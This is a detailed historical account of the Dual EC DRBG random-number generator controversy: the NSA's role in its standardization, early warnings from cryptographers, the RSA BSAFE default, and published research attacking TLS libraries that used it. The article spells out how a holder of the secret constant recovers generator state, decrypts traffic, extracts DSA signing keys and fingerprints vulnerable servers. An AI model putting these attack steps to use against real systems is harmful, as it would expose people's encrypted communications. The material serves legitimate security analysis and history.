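In May 2014 slides quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, Kelsey described how the NSA had responded to the concern about a trapdoor. The agency said it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices with those points to be eligible for FIPS validation. It also said that letting other users generate their own points would be reasonable. According to minutes published by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm as originally specified, and NIST thought a backdoor unlikely.

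The first part of the answer offered little reassurance, because a secure, classified procedure could keep e from foreign spies and still leave the NSA with a copy. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the committee's reviewers, conceded that the statement might be literally true. But he saw no clear justification for the secrecy, since the agency could have generated the points by a secure method and published that method.

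The second part was a real practical concern, but it didn't require everyone to use the same points. Two computers can communicate without using the same random-number generator, since each only has to produce numbers that others cannot predict. NIST could have recommended a new Q for general use and kept the NSA's as an option for the older devices. Preneel therefore called the NSA's argument, "the protection of the existing investment", very weak. Lipner thought the existing devices might have been enough reason to include the algorithm, but he saw no sign that NIST had questioned how important they were.

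Richard George gave a different account at a conference in May 2014. From 2003 to 2011, he had been technical director of the Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the NSA that protects the government's own communications. According to a transcript by Bernstein and colleagues, he said the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected no one else to choose it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He also said he had told the standard's writers that others could put in any parameters they wanted, provided that the NSA's remained available.

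George's account agrees with Kelsey's slides that the NSA did not object to alternative points. But the validation clause required every company that wanted to sell the generator to the government to use the agency's own points. If the NSA expected to be the only user, it also had no evident need for an international standard, or to pay RSA Security to make Dual EC the default in its software, as Reuters reported in December 2013 that it had. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the validation clause or on its instructions to Johnson.

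### Two names on the title page

NIST began its own publication because X9 was slow, kept its documents from the public, and did not write with FIPS validation in mind. Kelsey also said it was hard to get academics to comment on texts they could not read. NIST worked on SP 800-90 in parallel with X9.82, using essentially the same text. It released a draft on 16 December 2005 and accepted public comments until 1 February 2006. Cryptographers soon reported flaws in Dual EC's output, but NIST kept the generator in the final version in June 2006.

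Barker and Kelsey were the only listed authors of SP 800-90. In *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey (2014) wrote that NIST and the NSA had written both SP 800-90 and X9.82. A few months later, he explained that NIST had sometimes named NSA co-authors in the acknowledgements rather than the author list, and gave SP 800-90A as an example. The NSA had to clear its employees' names before publication, and according to the briefing minutes, NIST did not always have time to wait. Readers of the acknowledgements in 2006 could learn that NSA employees had helped, but not that the agency had supplied one of the generators and its constants.

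NIST was more open about this in private. Matthew Campagna of Pitney Bowes emailed questions to Kelsey, and Barker replied on 3 February 2006. She told him that Kelsey was not the person to ask about Dual EC and that she had forwarded his email to Wallner and a colleague at the NSA. The journalist Jeff Larson obtained her reply in January 2014, and Bernstein and colleagues later published it.

Kelsey had said much the same in notes on an internal draft of X9.82. Above a section on generators based on hard mathematical problems, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked "Don or Dan or one of the NSA guys" to look it over. The draft then suggested Dual EC for a "very conservative system design" that did not need much speed, because the security of the whole system would rest on a single well-known problem. Below this, he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for someone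 who understood the attacks to step in. SP 800-90 made a similar case for Dual EC without expressing these doubts.

These documents leave little doubt that Dual EC and its points came from the NSA, and that NIST relied on the agency to judge them. Bernstein and colleagues go further, writing of the NSA's "control over NIST and ANSI" and ANSI's control over ISO. They say that the available documents and news stories "strongly suggest" a coordinated attack on the whole process by which random-number generators reach users. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* (2014) lists events that such an attack would explain, but does not try to settle whether the NSA created Dual EC with a backdoor.

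Much of the evidence that the NSA controlled the process is that it made requests and the standards bodies agreed to them. The bodies might have agreed without any pressure. NIST lacked the expertise to argue about elliptic curves, and Kelsey recalled that Dual EC had a "champion", whom he did not name, on the X9.82 editing committee. He also wrote that the committee ignored or played down outside comments.

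## Who warned about it before 2013, and why did it stay in the standard?

Cryptographers raised two objections to Dual EC before 2013. They showed that its output is slightly biased, which anyone with a computer can check. They also warned that whoever made the constant Q might hold a number that would let them predict the output, though no outsider could check whether they did. Both objections were public by August 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard until 2014.

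### A bias of one point in 65,536

The bias exists because the generator drops only 16 bits. Some 240-bit blocks match more points on the curve than others, and Dual EC produces those blocks more often. The effect is extreme on the small curve from the earlier examples. If the generator drops the top two of five binary digits, a random point gives 0 and 5 each twice as often as it gives each of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and it never gives 4.

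On P-256 the differences are much smaller. A block matches about 65,536 points on average, and the count typically differs from that by about 256. A block with 256 extra points appears only 0.4 percent more often than it should.

Kristian Gjøsteen, a mathematician at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sent NIST a paper in March 2006 that called Dual EC "flawed". Don Johnson's 2004 workshop slides had already discussed biases in the output and suggested ways to deal with them, but Bernstein and colleagues report that Gjøsteen showed a stronger bias. He described an algorithm that predicts the next bit correctly about 50.11 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.0011 over guessing. An observer who has the first 239 bits of a block can get this result by counting the points for each of the two possible values of the last bit and betting on the value with more. The two counts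 differ by an average of about 290 out of a total of about 131,000, which gives the advantage of 0.0011.

Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, two cryptographers in Eindhoven, found the same weakness independently. For *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* (2006), they generated 1,320,000 blocks and counted the points for each. The counts followed a bell curve centred on 65,537.0, whereas random strings would average 65,536. Their test attributes a block to Dual EC if its count is above 65,536. They calculated that the test is right with probability 0.50078, barely better than a coin toss. Averaging over 4,000 blocks (120 kilobytes) raises the figure to about 0.549, and the counting took two and a half hours on an ordinary computer.

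A tester who moved the cutoff to 65,536.5, midway between the two averages, would need roughly 700,000 blocks, or 21 megabytes, to be right 95 percent of the time. That is a lot of output for a web server's nonces, but a tiny fraction of the 129 gigabytes the standard allowed between reseedings.

Schoenmakers and Sidorenko concluded that the generator was insecure. They were right by the usual definition, under which a pseudorandom generator fails if any efficient test can tell its output from random bits. Their test did so without solving a discrete logarithm. The harm to someone generating keys was slight, and Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest. But he objected that a generator built on number theory should meet a higher standard than one built on ciphers, and that this one would have been hard to accept even if it had been built on ciphers.

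The two Eindhoven researchers noted that dropping many more bits would make their test impractical. They did not think this would rescue the design, because it would still lack a security proof, and they saw no reason to choose such a slow generator without one. Green (2013), in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, wrote that earlier elliptic-curve generators had kept only half to two-thirds of the x-coordinate. He found it baffling that NIST and the NSA had let the flaw through when researchers had already studied the issue. Keeping nearly all the bits made the generator faster, but it also left anyone who held d with only 16 bits to guess.

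### Comments that arrived in time

Gjøsteen's paper came six weeks after NIST's 1 February 2006 deadline for comments on its draft, but the deadline is a poor explanation for what happened to it. NIST considered comments that Matthew Campagna sent on 3 February and Johnson sent on 31 March, and it was still editing the document in May.

The same concern also reached NIST on time. NIST's *Comments Received on SP 800-90* (2006) includes an email of 27 January from Robert Zuccherato, chief cryptographer at Entrust, the company Johnson worked for. Zuccherato cited a 2005 paper that seemed to indicate that perhaps fewer than half the bits of an x-coordinate are indistinguishable from random. He asked NIST to take this into account, or at least to explain how it related to the block length. He also wrote that generating both P and Q at random could not be worse for security and might be better.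 He did not oppose the generator, and in the same email he asked NIST to delete the phrase "already sluggish" as too negative.

Microsoft's comments, which Kristin Lauter submitted on the last day, came close to describing the trapdoor. Microsoft favoured choosing parameters by an open process that others could verify. It also noted that if Q = rP for some number r, the system would amount to "having a secret r". But it considered this case more secure and did not ask who might know r. On P-256, Q always has this form because every point is a multiple of P.

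Schoenmakers and Sidorenko came just as close to describing the backdoor. They printed both points and remarked that the constant α for which P = αQ was difficult to determine because the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Their α is the attacker's d, and a person who had made Q from P could know it without solving that problem.

### The Certicom patent

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialized in elliptic-curve cryptography, had already considered that possibility. Both took part in the X9 discussions. In January 2005, Certicom filed a provisional patent application in their names. It claimed a way to exploit the generator and ways to prevent that, but not the invention of Dual EC itself.

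The application explained that someone who knew the logarithm relating the two points could use one output to narrow the next state to between 2^6 and 2^19 possibilities, then use another output to identify the right one. It stated that "standardizers or implementers" might know this logarithm. It also proposed using it for key escrow, in which a third party can recover users' keys, for example for law enforcement. The third party would need to see an earlier output directly, and the application noted that the opening exchange of TLS supplies one. Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on real TLS software nine years later.

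To prevent escrow, the application proposed hashing an arbitrary string and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. P should either come from a similar procedure or be an already established point. According to Johnson's email of October 2004, the NSA had rejected essentially the same idea and forbidden him to discuss it.

The US government saw the application early. The patent office sends filings that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend keeping them secret. It referred Certicom's first filing to the Department of Defense in spring 2005, and the department recommended against secrecy in February 2006. Certicom filed the full application in January 2006, and the office referred it that March. The Navy had no comments, and the NSA recommended against secrecy in April 2007.

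Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005. This is likely, since the NSA is part of the Department of Defense and is its expert on codes, but in their account of the patent file, the agency itself appears only in the second review. The NSA's 2007 recommendation is weak evidence of its intentions, because the World Intellectual Property Organization had already published the application in full on 27 July 2006. The department's February 2006 answer is more informative because the application could still have been kept secret then. An agency with a backdoor to protect had a reason to request secrecy, but Certicom would also have learned from a secrecy order that the government took the matter seriously.

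Certicom's patent application was published about a month after NIST issued SP 800-90. Lange points out in *Dual EC backdoor was patented by Certicom?* that no company had yet had an implementation certified. Anyone choosing a generator could in principle have read the application, which named Dual_EC_DRBG and explained how the attack worked. The patent that the European Patent Office granted in 2012 still identifies the generator as a method in the X9.82 draft. But Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* states that Certicom never drew public attention to its filings or the possibility of a backdoor. The filings went generally unnoticed until 28 December 2013, when Lange described them at a hacker conference in Germany and credited a tweet by someone called "nymble".

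Before the standard appeared, Brown also remarked publicly, in a March 2006 paper on the generator's security, that an adversary might know a d with dQ = P. Three days after submitting the paper, he revised it to acknowledge Gjøsteen's independent work, and he repeated the remark in a later paper with Gjøsteen. But the remark was a comment on a proof. In it, Brown concluded that it was "generally preferable" for Q to be random, and he did not say that NIST had published a Q of unknown origin.

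### The talk in Santa Barbara

Niels Ferguson told the X9 group about the trapdoor in 2005, and the group responded by permitting other points. The wider public heard of it in August 2007, when Ferguson and Dan Shumow presented the attack and their experiment with points of their own at the annual Crypto conference. They spoke at its "rump session", an evening of short talks on very recent results.

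Shumow and Ferguson listed the claim that NIST had intentionally built in a back door under the heading "What we are not saying". This caution was justified, because their slides contained no evidence about anyone's conduct. But they also did not mention that the standards group had heard the same warning in 2005 and kept the points, which would have made the question of intent more pressing.

Bruce Schneier wrote about the suspected backdoor for a general audience on 15 November 2007, in a *Wired* article titled *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* He compared the unknown numbers to a skeleton key. He said he didn't know whether anyone had them, but that the NSA, one of its employees, or someone at NIST or in the ANSI group might. He advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances and recommended CTR_DRBG or Hash_DRBG instead.

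Schneier also admitted that he could not see what the NSA stood to gain, because the trapdoor was so obvious and he thought the generator was too slow for anyone to use willingly. When he posted the article on his blog as *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, readers offered explanations. One suggested that Dual EC was a decoy and that the real weakness lay in one of the other three generators. Another supposed that an NSA mathematician had been ordered to build a backdoor and had deliberately made it slow and conspicuous. A third wrote that the agency might be counting on programmers who knew little cryptography and would implement the algorithm as published. That guess required no elaborate plot, and it explained why an obvious trapdoor might still be worth planting.

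Several readers recalled DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s. The NSA had changed some of the constants in DES without explanation, and people suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful attack and found that the changes had strengthened DES against it. This precedent gave people a reason to trust unexplained constants from the NSA. One reader answered that the DES key had also been shortened, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key.

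### NIST's reply to Schneier

Elaine Barker replied for NIST in a letter of 28 November 2007, which Bernstein and colleagues quote. She wrote that NIST had seen no evidence that anyone had "or will ever have" the numbers needed to use the back door, so it was keeping the algorithm in the standard for the time being.

An outsider probably could not have found evidence that the NSA knew d. The most direct proof would have been d itself, but computing it from the published points takes about 2^128 steps. An attack would also have been hard to detect, because the holder of d only has to record traffic and do the calculation elsewhere. The victim's software runs normally, and its logs contain no trace of the attack. Studying Q would not have helped, since a point made from a secret number looks the same as one drawn at random. The only realistic source of evidence was a leak by someone who knew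 how the NSA had made the points or what it had done with d.

So NIST would have had no evidence whether or not the NSA held the number, and that lack of evidence could not count in the generator's favour. By adding "or will ever have", NIST also made a prediction about future mathematics and leaks, on which a lack of evidence in 2007 had no bearing.

On the day Schneier's article appeared, the programmer Hal Finney noted in *Possible backdoor in FIPS SP 800-90 PRNG* (2007) that NIST required anyone who generated other points to keep the starting values, so that users could verify them. He asked why NIST had not published the starting values for its own points. If they existed, NIST could settle most of the doubt by releasing them.

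Finney saw that publishing a starting value for Q might not rule out a backdoor, because P came from NIST's older signature standard. A designer could have hashed a string to get Q, kept Q private, multiplied it by a chosen d to get P, and published P first. Years later, the designer could reveal Q and its string, and Q would pass the check. This would have required someone to plan Dual EC before NIST published P-256. Certicom's application allowed the use of an already established P, but Finney wanted NIST to generate both points afresh, which would have ruled out even this scenario. Nothing in Dual EC required the old P.

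NIST had no starting values to publish because the NSA had supplied the points and kept their origin classified. NIST had Johnson's email, which described Q as essentially the public key for a random private key. The email did not prove that anyone had kept the private key, so Barker's statement may have been literally true. But NIST's own files contained a reason to doubt Q's origin, and Schneier and his readers did not know about the email.

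The critics had shown exactly how the attack worked, demonstrated it with their own elliptic curve points, and identified the one number it required. A standards body can't withdraw an algorithm over every suspicion, but this evidence was more specific than that. Withdrawal would have caused little disruption, because the same document specified three faster generators and only the owners of existing Dual EC devices stood to lose.

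### Why the warnings had so little effect

Much of the knowledge stayed inside the standards group or in documents few people read. Brown and Vanstone apparently did not report their discovery to ANSI. Kelsey and Johnson had discussed the origin of Q by email. Ferguson spoke up, but the group's documents were not public, and the group responded with an appendix on alternative points without explaining what danger they were meant to avert. Finney had to work out the reason for them from Shumow and Ferguson's slides.

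A few days after Lange's talk, Brown defended his part in this on a mailing list for internet cryptographers. In the email, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, he wrote that he had tried to make sure the possibility of a backdoor was publicly known, "at first quietly: with a patent", and with the remark in his 2006 paper. He said others then publicized it much more, which seemed sufficient to him, and that he had expected the publicity to make the X9 group and NIST withdraw the default points. Bernstein (2014) asked sarcastically whether Brown had publicized the backdoor by "quietly" claiming to have invented it.

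Brown also defended the standards. He did not see how anyone could regard them as subverted, though he allowed that he might be biased or naive. He still recommended Dual EC, with points other than the NSA's, for systems that could tolerate the delay, because it had a refereed security analysis and nobody had found a major new attack since. This is a reasonable case for using the algorithm with a verifiably random Q and more bits dropped, but a weak defence of the standard, which recommended the NSA's points and required them for federal validation. Brown's theorem did not cover a Q of unknown origin, and he knew in 2005 that such a Q might conceal a backdoor.

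The two objections also did not strengthen each other. Critics could show that the bias was a real defect, but it did little harm to keys and nonces, so NIST could treat it as minor. NIST could treat the trapdoor as hypothetical because critics could not show that anyone was able to carry out the disastrous attack they described. Yet dropping about half of each x-coordinate would have answered both objections, and Zuccherato had cited research that pointed toward this fix before anyone outside the standards group publicly mentioned a trapdoor. NIST already depended on the NSA's judgment about elliptic curves, and nobody on its staff could challenge the agency on the issue.

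The generator's slowness then made the question seem to have little practical importance. Schneier had said it was too slow for anyone to use willingly, and Bernstein and colleagues write that by the end of 2007 the public cryptographic community regarded Dual EC as dead. Researchers who believed that had little reason to keep pressing NIST or to check which companies were using it. But in 2013, NIST's list of validated generators showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries.

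## Which products used it, and could their encrypted traffic be read?

RSA Security made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, an encryption library it sold to other software companies. Microsoft and the OpenSSL project offered it as an option in their own libraries. In 2014, ten researchers put a secret number of their own into these libraries and decrypted test connections. The attack took a few seconds against one version of BSAFE and about three hours in the slowest case they timed.

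### A default in other companies' products

Most companies that need encryption in a product use an existing library, and their programmers may never ask which random-number generator it uses. The library's default therefore ends up in products whose makers did not choose it. Green, who covered the affair in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* and other blog posts, writes that RSA's BSAFE library made Dual EC its default in 2004. He says RSA had not exactly kept this secret, but no cryptographers had known. Threatpost reported that BSAFE was in a good number of commercial and open-source packages as well as RSA's own products.

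SChannel, the Windows component that handles TLS for Internet Explorer and Microsoft's IIS web server, used Dual EC only if someone had made it the default for the whole system. The standard edition of OpenSSL, a free library that many Linux web servers use, did not contain Dual EC. A separate OpenSSL module for users who needed FIPS validation did, but a program had to switch Dual EC on.

Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* (2014) reports hundreds of FIPS-certified implementations. A certificate shows that a company wrote the code and a laboratory tested it, but not that any customer ran it.

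### The RSA contract

Dual EC was an odd choice for BSAFE because it was so slow. Green points out that RSA designed the library for Java programs and embedded devices, where computing power is scarce. If one large customer wanted Dual EC, RSA could have offered it as an option and left a faster generator as the default.

In December 2013, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC "the preferred, or default, method for number generation in the BSafe software" (quoted in Bernstein et al.). RSA disputed the story, but Green found its response unclear and wrote only that the company "sort of denies this".

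The quoted sentence describes a payment and a default setting but does not accuse RSA of knowing about a backdoor. RSA could therefore deny that it had knowingly weakened its product without contradicting Reuters about the payment. Thomas Ptacek (2015), in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?*, dates the alleged payment to early 2004, before Certicom's patent filing and before Niels Ferguson warned the X9 group, so RSA may well have been unaware of the problem when it made the deal. Ignorance is harder to claim for the later years, because RSA belonged to the X9 committee, as Green notes, and Dual EC was still BSAFE's default six years after Shumow and Ferguson publicly described the trapdoor.

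Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, explained why the company had made Dual EC the default in many toolkits in his opening speech at the RSA Conference in February 2014. Checkoway and colleagues quote him as saying that RSA's market for encryption tools was increasingly limited to the federal government and companies that sold to it, and that making Dual EC the default "allowed us to meet government certification requirements".

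Coviello's reason explains, at most, why RSA later kept Dual EC as the default. It doesn't explain RSA's decision in 2004, when no certificate could have depended on Dual EC because NIST did not issue the final version of SP 800-90 until June 2006. Even then, a company did not need Dual EC to get a certificate, since SP 800-90 contained three faster generators that also qualified for validation.

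Early use of the generator became a reason to standardize it unchanged, and after 2006 the standard became the reason to use it. Neither reason had any bearing on whether the generator was secure. By Kelsey's account, the X9 group kept the NSA's points in 2005 partly because at least one vendor had already built a product with them. Kelsey did not name the vendor. RSA fits the description, but that identification is a guess. Green argues that a company would have been deeply suspicious if the NSA had asked it to adopt a strange, non-standard algorithm, whereas NIST's approval made the same algorithm look safe.

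### Four libraries with a substitute secret

Checkoway and colleagues tested what someone who knew d could do to BSAFE's C and Java versions, SChannel, and the OpenSSL module. They did not know d for the standard's points, so they made a new Q from a secret number they chose.

The researchers then had to put the new Q into each library. OpenSSL's source code is public, which made the change simple. RSA and Microsoft distributed only compiled code, so the researchers had to work out where the points were and what else depended on them. The C version of BSAFE held three tables of precomputed multiples of each point, with 65, 517 and 573 entries, and the team computed new tables to match the new Q. The Java version came with a digital signature and checks against tampering, which they bypassed before signing the altered file themselves. For Windows, they wrote a program that replaced Q in the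 memory of a running process.

The team ran the altered libraries as TLS servers, recorded the traffic, and attacked the recordings, as an eavesdropper would. A real attacker who knew d for the standard's points could skip the reverse engineering and attack BSAFE and SChannel as shipped.

### Why 28 bytes cost more than 30

A TLS server sends its session ID and nonce unencrypted. The session ID can reveal a full 30-byte block of Dual EC output, but the nonce contains a timestamp and only 28 random bytes.

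An attacker who sees a full 30-byte block has to guess only the 16 bits that Dual EC dropped from the x-coordinate, which gives 65,536 candidates. If she sees only 28 bytes, she also has to guess 16 bits at the other end of the x-coordinate, which gives about 4.3 billion candidates, of which about 2.1 billion correspond to points on the curve.

If the attacker has a full block and a few bytes of the next one, she can check each candidate state by comparing her prediction with those extra bytes. With only 28 bytes, she has no extra bytes to compare, so each check is slower. Against the Java version of BSAFE, she has to use each candidate state to generate the server's 32-byte secret, compute the matching public value, and compare that with the value the server sent.

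This check adds five point multiplications to the one by d. These five are fast because they multiply only P and Q, which lets the attacker use tables prepared in advance. In the researchers' code, each took about 6 microseconds, compared with about 98 for multiplying a new point by d.

### What each library gave away

The C version of BSAFE was the easiest target because it saved unused output. It requested random bytes from Dual EC in multiples of 30 and kept the remainder for later. The nonce therefore continued where the session ID had stopped, and an eavesdropper who joined the two had 60 consecutive bytes. Those bytes included a full block followed by at least one byte of the next. The attacker did not know where the block began and had to try up to 30 positions, but that meant testing only about a million candidate points. Saving leftover output makes sense when the generator is slow,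 so this weakness can be explained without assuming bad intent.

The Java version filled the session ID with 20 bytes copied from the nonce and a fixed 12-byte text identifying the software, so the attacker had only the nonce's 28 bytes of Dual EC output.

SChannel generated the session ID first, then the server's secret for the key exchange, and then the nonce. This order was less convenient for an attacker because Dual EC's trapdoor reveals only later outputs, so the nonce could not reveal the secret used in the same connection. The attacker could instead start from a nonce in an earlier connection and run the generator forward. Windows handled connections in several threads (parallel strands of a program), each with its own generator state, so the attacker might have to search back through several connections to find one from the same thread. But SChannel also reused its key-exchange secret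 for two hours across all threads, so recovering it once let the attacker decrypt every connection of this type in that period.

If the attacker had recorded only one connection, she had to use the session ID. SChannel replaced its first four bytes with their remainder after division by 20,000, which left about 215,000 possibilities for the original bytes. These possibilities and the 16 dropped bits together produced about 14 billion candidates, making the attack roughly three times slower.

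Microsoft's code also contained a mistake that undid the March 2007 change to the standard. The code computed the extra update at the end of each request but discarded the result, so it effectively ran the 2006 version. Because SChannel supplied no additional input, the mistake only saved the attacker some work. With additional input, it might have protected users.

OpenSSL's certified module did not work with Dual EC. A fault in its self-test shut the generator down as soon as a program started it. The tests had missed the fault because it did not occur in the module's test mode. For this reason, Checkoway and colleagues describe the exploitability of Dual EC as fragile. They repaired the fault and attacked the repaired module. The repair was easy, and other companies held many private validations of the module, so one of them might have fixed the code without telling the OpenSSL project.

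The repaired OpenSSL exposed a full block and two more bytes in its session ID, so the attacker could recover the state at that point almost immediately. But it was the only one of the four libraries that supplied additional input. For each request, it mixed in the time in seconds, the microseconds, a counter, and the process ID. The seconds were visible in the nonce. The microseconds had about a million possible values, and the process ID usually had 32,768. The counter started at zero when the program launched and rose with every request, so the attacker could guess it easily on a freshly started server but not on one that had run for months.

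The table gives the worst-case attack times that Checkoway and colleagues reported for a 16-processor cluster. The last column gives their estimate of how many ordinary four-core Intel processors it would take to finish the attack in one second on average.

| Library and situation | Worst case in minutes | Processors for one second |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 0.04 | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | 63.96 | 38,500 |
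| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 62.97 | 37,100 |
| SChannel, using one connection | 182.64 | 106,000 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only microseconds unknown | 0.02 | 3 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number also unknown | 83.32 | 44,200 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, k bits of the counter also unknown | 2^k × 83.32 | 2^k × 44,200 |

The attack time in the last row grows quickly with the number of unknown bits in the counter. With ten unknown bits, the same cluster would need up to 59 days. For the other libraries, Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack would cost between $0.00001 and $1. They considered a cluster of about 100,000 processors realistic for a powerful attacker, since the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 already had about 80,000.

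### From one connection to many

The amount of computation needed per connection matters to an eavesdropper who wants to read a whole country's traffic. Seven of the ten researchers judge, on a summary page, that such dragnet surveillance was probably possible for connections made with BSAFE for C. For the other libraries, they say, it would depend on the attacker's computers, the amount of traffic, and sometimes what the attacker knew about the server.

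Bernstein and colleagues point out that once the attacker has a server's state, she can follow the generator forward and read all later connections to that server, whoever makes them. Against BSAFE for Java, a single Intel processor would need about 11 hours on average to find the state. After that, each connection would take little computation, as long as she could keep track of how much output the server had used. BSAFE had an option to reseed the generator at every request, which would have stopped her from following it, but the option was off by default.

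The attack can also reveal the server's long-term signing key. In DSA, the server signs a message m with its private key a and a fresh secret number k, and sends a signature made of two numbers, R and S. Anyone who learns k can compute the key:

a = (S·k − H(m)) / R modulo q,

where H(m) is the hash of the message and q is a public prime. When the server uses Dual EC to generate k, an attacker who has found the state can compute k too. Checkoway and colleagues recovered signing keys in this way, and a single broken connection was enough. The key itself need not have come from Dual EC, so a server could lose a key that it had generated safely years before. To use the stolen key, though, an attacker has to intercept connections actively. Servers that signed with RSA were not exposed to this, because an RSA signature needs no such secret number.

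### Richard George's challenge

Richard George, the former NSA technical director who said the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use, doubted that the attack would work in practice. In his May 2014 talk, which Bernstein and colleagues transcribe, he said critics did not realize how hard it was to get the information they assumed an attacker would have. He had challenged them to generate their own parameters and show that they could recover the secrets in real life, and he said no one had done it yet.

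By then, people had done it at least twice. Shumow and Ferguson had also reported a similar experiment in 2007. In December 2013, the programmer Aris Adamantiadis published code that recovered the generator's state from 30 bytes of output, using points he had generated himself. Project Bullrun's *Performance of the attacks* (2014) calls this the first publicly available code for the attack and says it took 12.1 seconds on the team's reference processor. Checkoway and his coauthors posted their attacks on complete TLS connections in April 2014, a month before George spoke.

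George had a point about the difficulty. Checkoway and colleagues themselves call the attack that Shumow and Ferguson described "highly oversimplified" because it ignores how many bytes a protocol reveals, in what order, and with what additional input. Depending on these details, an attack could take seconds or hours, and an unlucky attacker might never break the repaired OpenSSL. But the details did not protect users of BSAFE, the only library in the study that used Dual EC by default, from someone who knew d and had a modest computing cluster.

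The researchers attacked altered software in a laboratory, and George could still object to that. They had to replace the standard's points with their own because, as *Exploitability in TLS* confirms, they did not have the secret number, d, for the originals. The substitution doesn't make the attack times unrealistic, because multiplying a point by one random 256-bit number takes about as long as multiplying it by another. A designer who planned the attack could also have picked a d that made the multiplication faster. The experiments show how much traffic someone with the real d could have read, but not whether anyone ever had it. The results would have been the same if the NSA had deleted d on the day it made the points.

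### The search for vulnerable servers

Checkoway and colleagues also tried to count the servers that ran these libraries. They contacted addresses across the internet on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and 21.8 million servers responded with the opening message of a TLS handshake. BSAFE for Java was easy to recognize because its session IDs contain fixed text, which 720 servers sent. About 2.7 million servers, or 12 percent, sent session IDs with the pattern left by SChannel's division by 20,000. The team queried 1,000 of these servers to identify their software, and 96 percent of the replies listed Microsoft.

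Neither figure measures how many servers used Dual EC. The SChannel servers used it only if an administrator had enabled it. The 720 servers are a minimum count for BSAFE, because the C version, which was by far the easiest to attack, sent no identifying text by default, and the team found no other way to recognize it. The scan also covered only servers that answered on the web port, so it missed most other devices that used BSAFE. Still, the results don't suggest that Dual EC protected a large share of public websites in 2014.

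An eavesdropper could use the same markers to identify vulnerable servers in recorded traffic without contacting them. Anyone with d could therefore use the text in BSAFE for Java to find connections worth attacking.

### Extended Random

In the Java version of BSAFE, the team also found code for an unofficial addition to TLS called Extended Random, which lets a browser send a longer nonce and ask the server for one of the same length. This is harmless with a secure generator, but with Dual EC it gives an attacker more of the generator's output to work from. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that it cuts the work from about 2^31 candidate points to 2^15. It also makes attacks feasible on larger curves such as P-521, where a block has 504 bits and the 224 random bits of an ordinary TLS nonce leave far too many to guess.

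In April 2008, Eric Rescorla, an independent consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed Extended Random to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that maintains TLS. The US Department of Defense had requested and paid for the work. Its stated reason was that 224 bits of public randomness from each side were too few, because the length should be at least twice the security level for "cryptographic parity".

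Bernstein and his coauthors reply that cryptographers do not commonly use the phrase "cryptographic parity", that the proposal did not define it, and that no known attack comes close to exploiting the 224-bit limit. A nonce only has to differ from one connection to the next. A server that generated a billion billion of them would have less than one chance in 10^31 of repeating one. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) reports two explanations its authors had heard: the NSA wrongly believed that longer nonces made TLS safer, or it wanted to make Dual EC easier to attack.

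Extended Random was one of several similar proposals. Ptacek read the IETF working group's emails and chat logs on all of them and counted five:

| Proposal | Date | Authors | Reason given for the extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque PRF | December 2006 | Rescorla, Salter | government systems need to include structured data |
| Extended Random | April 2008 | Rescorla, Salter | "cryptographic parity" |
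| Additional PRF Inputs | October 2009 | Jerry Solinas (NSA), Paul Hoffman | both reasons |
| Additional Random | February 2010 | Hoffman | "cryptographic parity" |
| RFC 6358 | January 2012 | Hoffman | a general framework for such additions |

The Department of Defense openly sponsored the first three. The IETF published the last as an experimental document but standardized none of them. Ptacek could find no sign that anyone discussed Extended Random when it appeared. During the earlier debate over Opaque PRF, Rescorla told the group that he had only limited insight into why it had been requested. In a later chat, he called the apparent concern about the quality of the random values "nuts", but said he did not object to the government adding more data in a private extension. Ptacek and Green reject the idea that Rescorla knowingly helped to plant a backdoor.

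Ptacek thought reasonable people could disagree about the NSA's motive, but leaned towards an innocent one. The proposals were mostly for government systems, and the agency had put its name on them, which would have been clumsy for a secret operation. He found the wish to include structured data plausible, but not the parity argument. He noticed that the demand for random bytes sometimes came from the IETF. Simon Josefsson, who worked on another TLS library, refused to support Additional Random until Hoffman required its contents to come from a random-number generator. But that was in 2010, and Extended Random had already contained such a requirement in 2008.

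At first, there was little evidence that products used Extended Random. The code for it was switched off in the team's copy of BSAFE for Java, and RSA had compiled their copy of the C version without it. The researchers switched on the Java code and confirmed that it worked and that the server generated the nonce and the extra bytes in one continuous run. A 2012 survey of TLS traffic had found clients requesting Extended Random in about one of every 77,000 connections. Threatpost presented the study as new evidence that the NSA had used a second cryptographic tool in BSAFE to facilitate spying, but Checkoway and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence that versions of the library supporting Extended Random had ever shipped.

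That evidence came from office printers, while engineers were introducing TLS 1.3. David Benjamin reported to the IETF's mailing list that some Canon printers rejected connections from browsers that supported it. The printers used BSAFE with Extended Random switched on, and RSA had given the extension the number 40, which the IETF later assigned to an essential part of TLS 1.3. Benjamin's colleagues had bought one of the models, a PIXMA MX492, and confirmed the fault.

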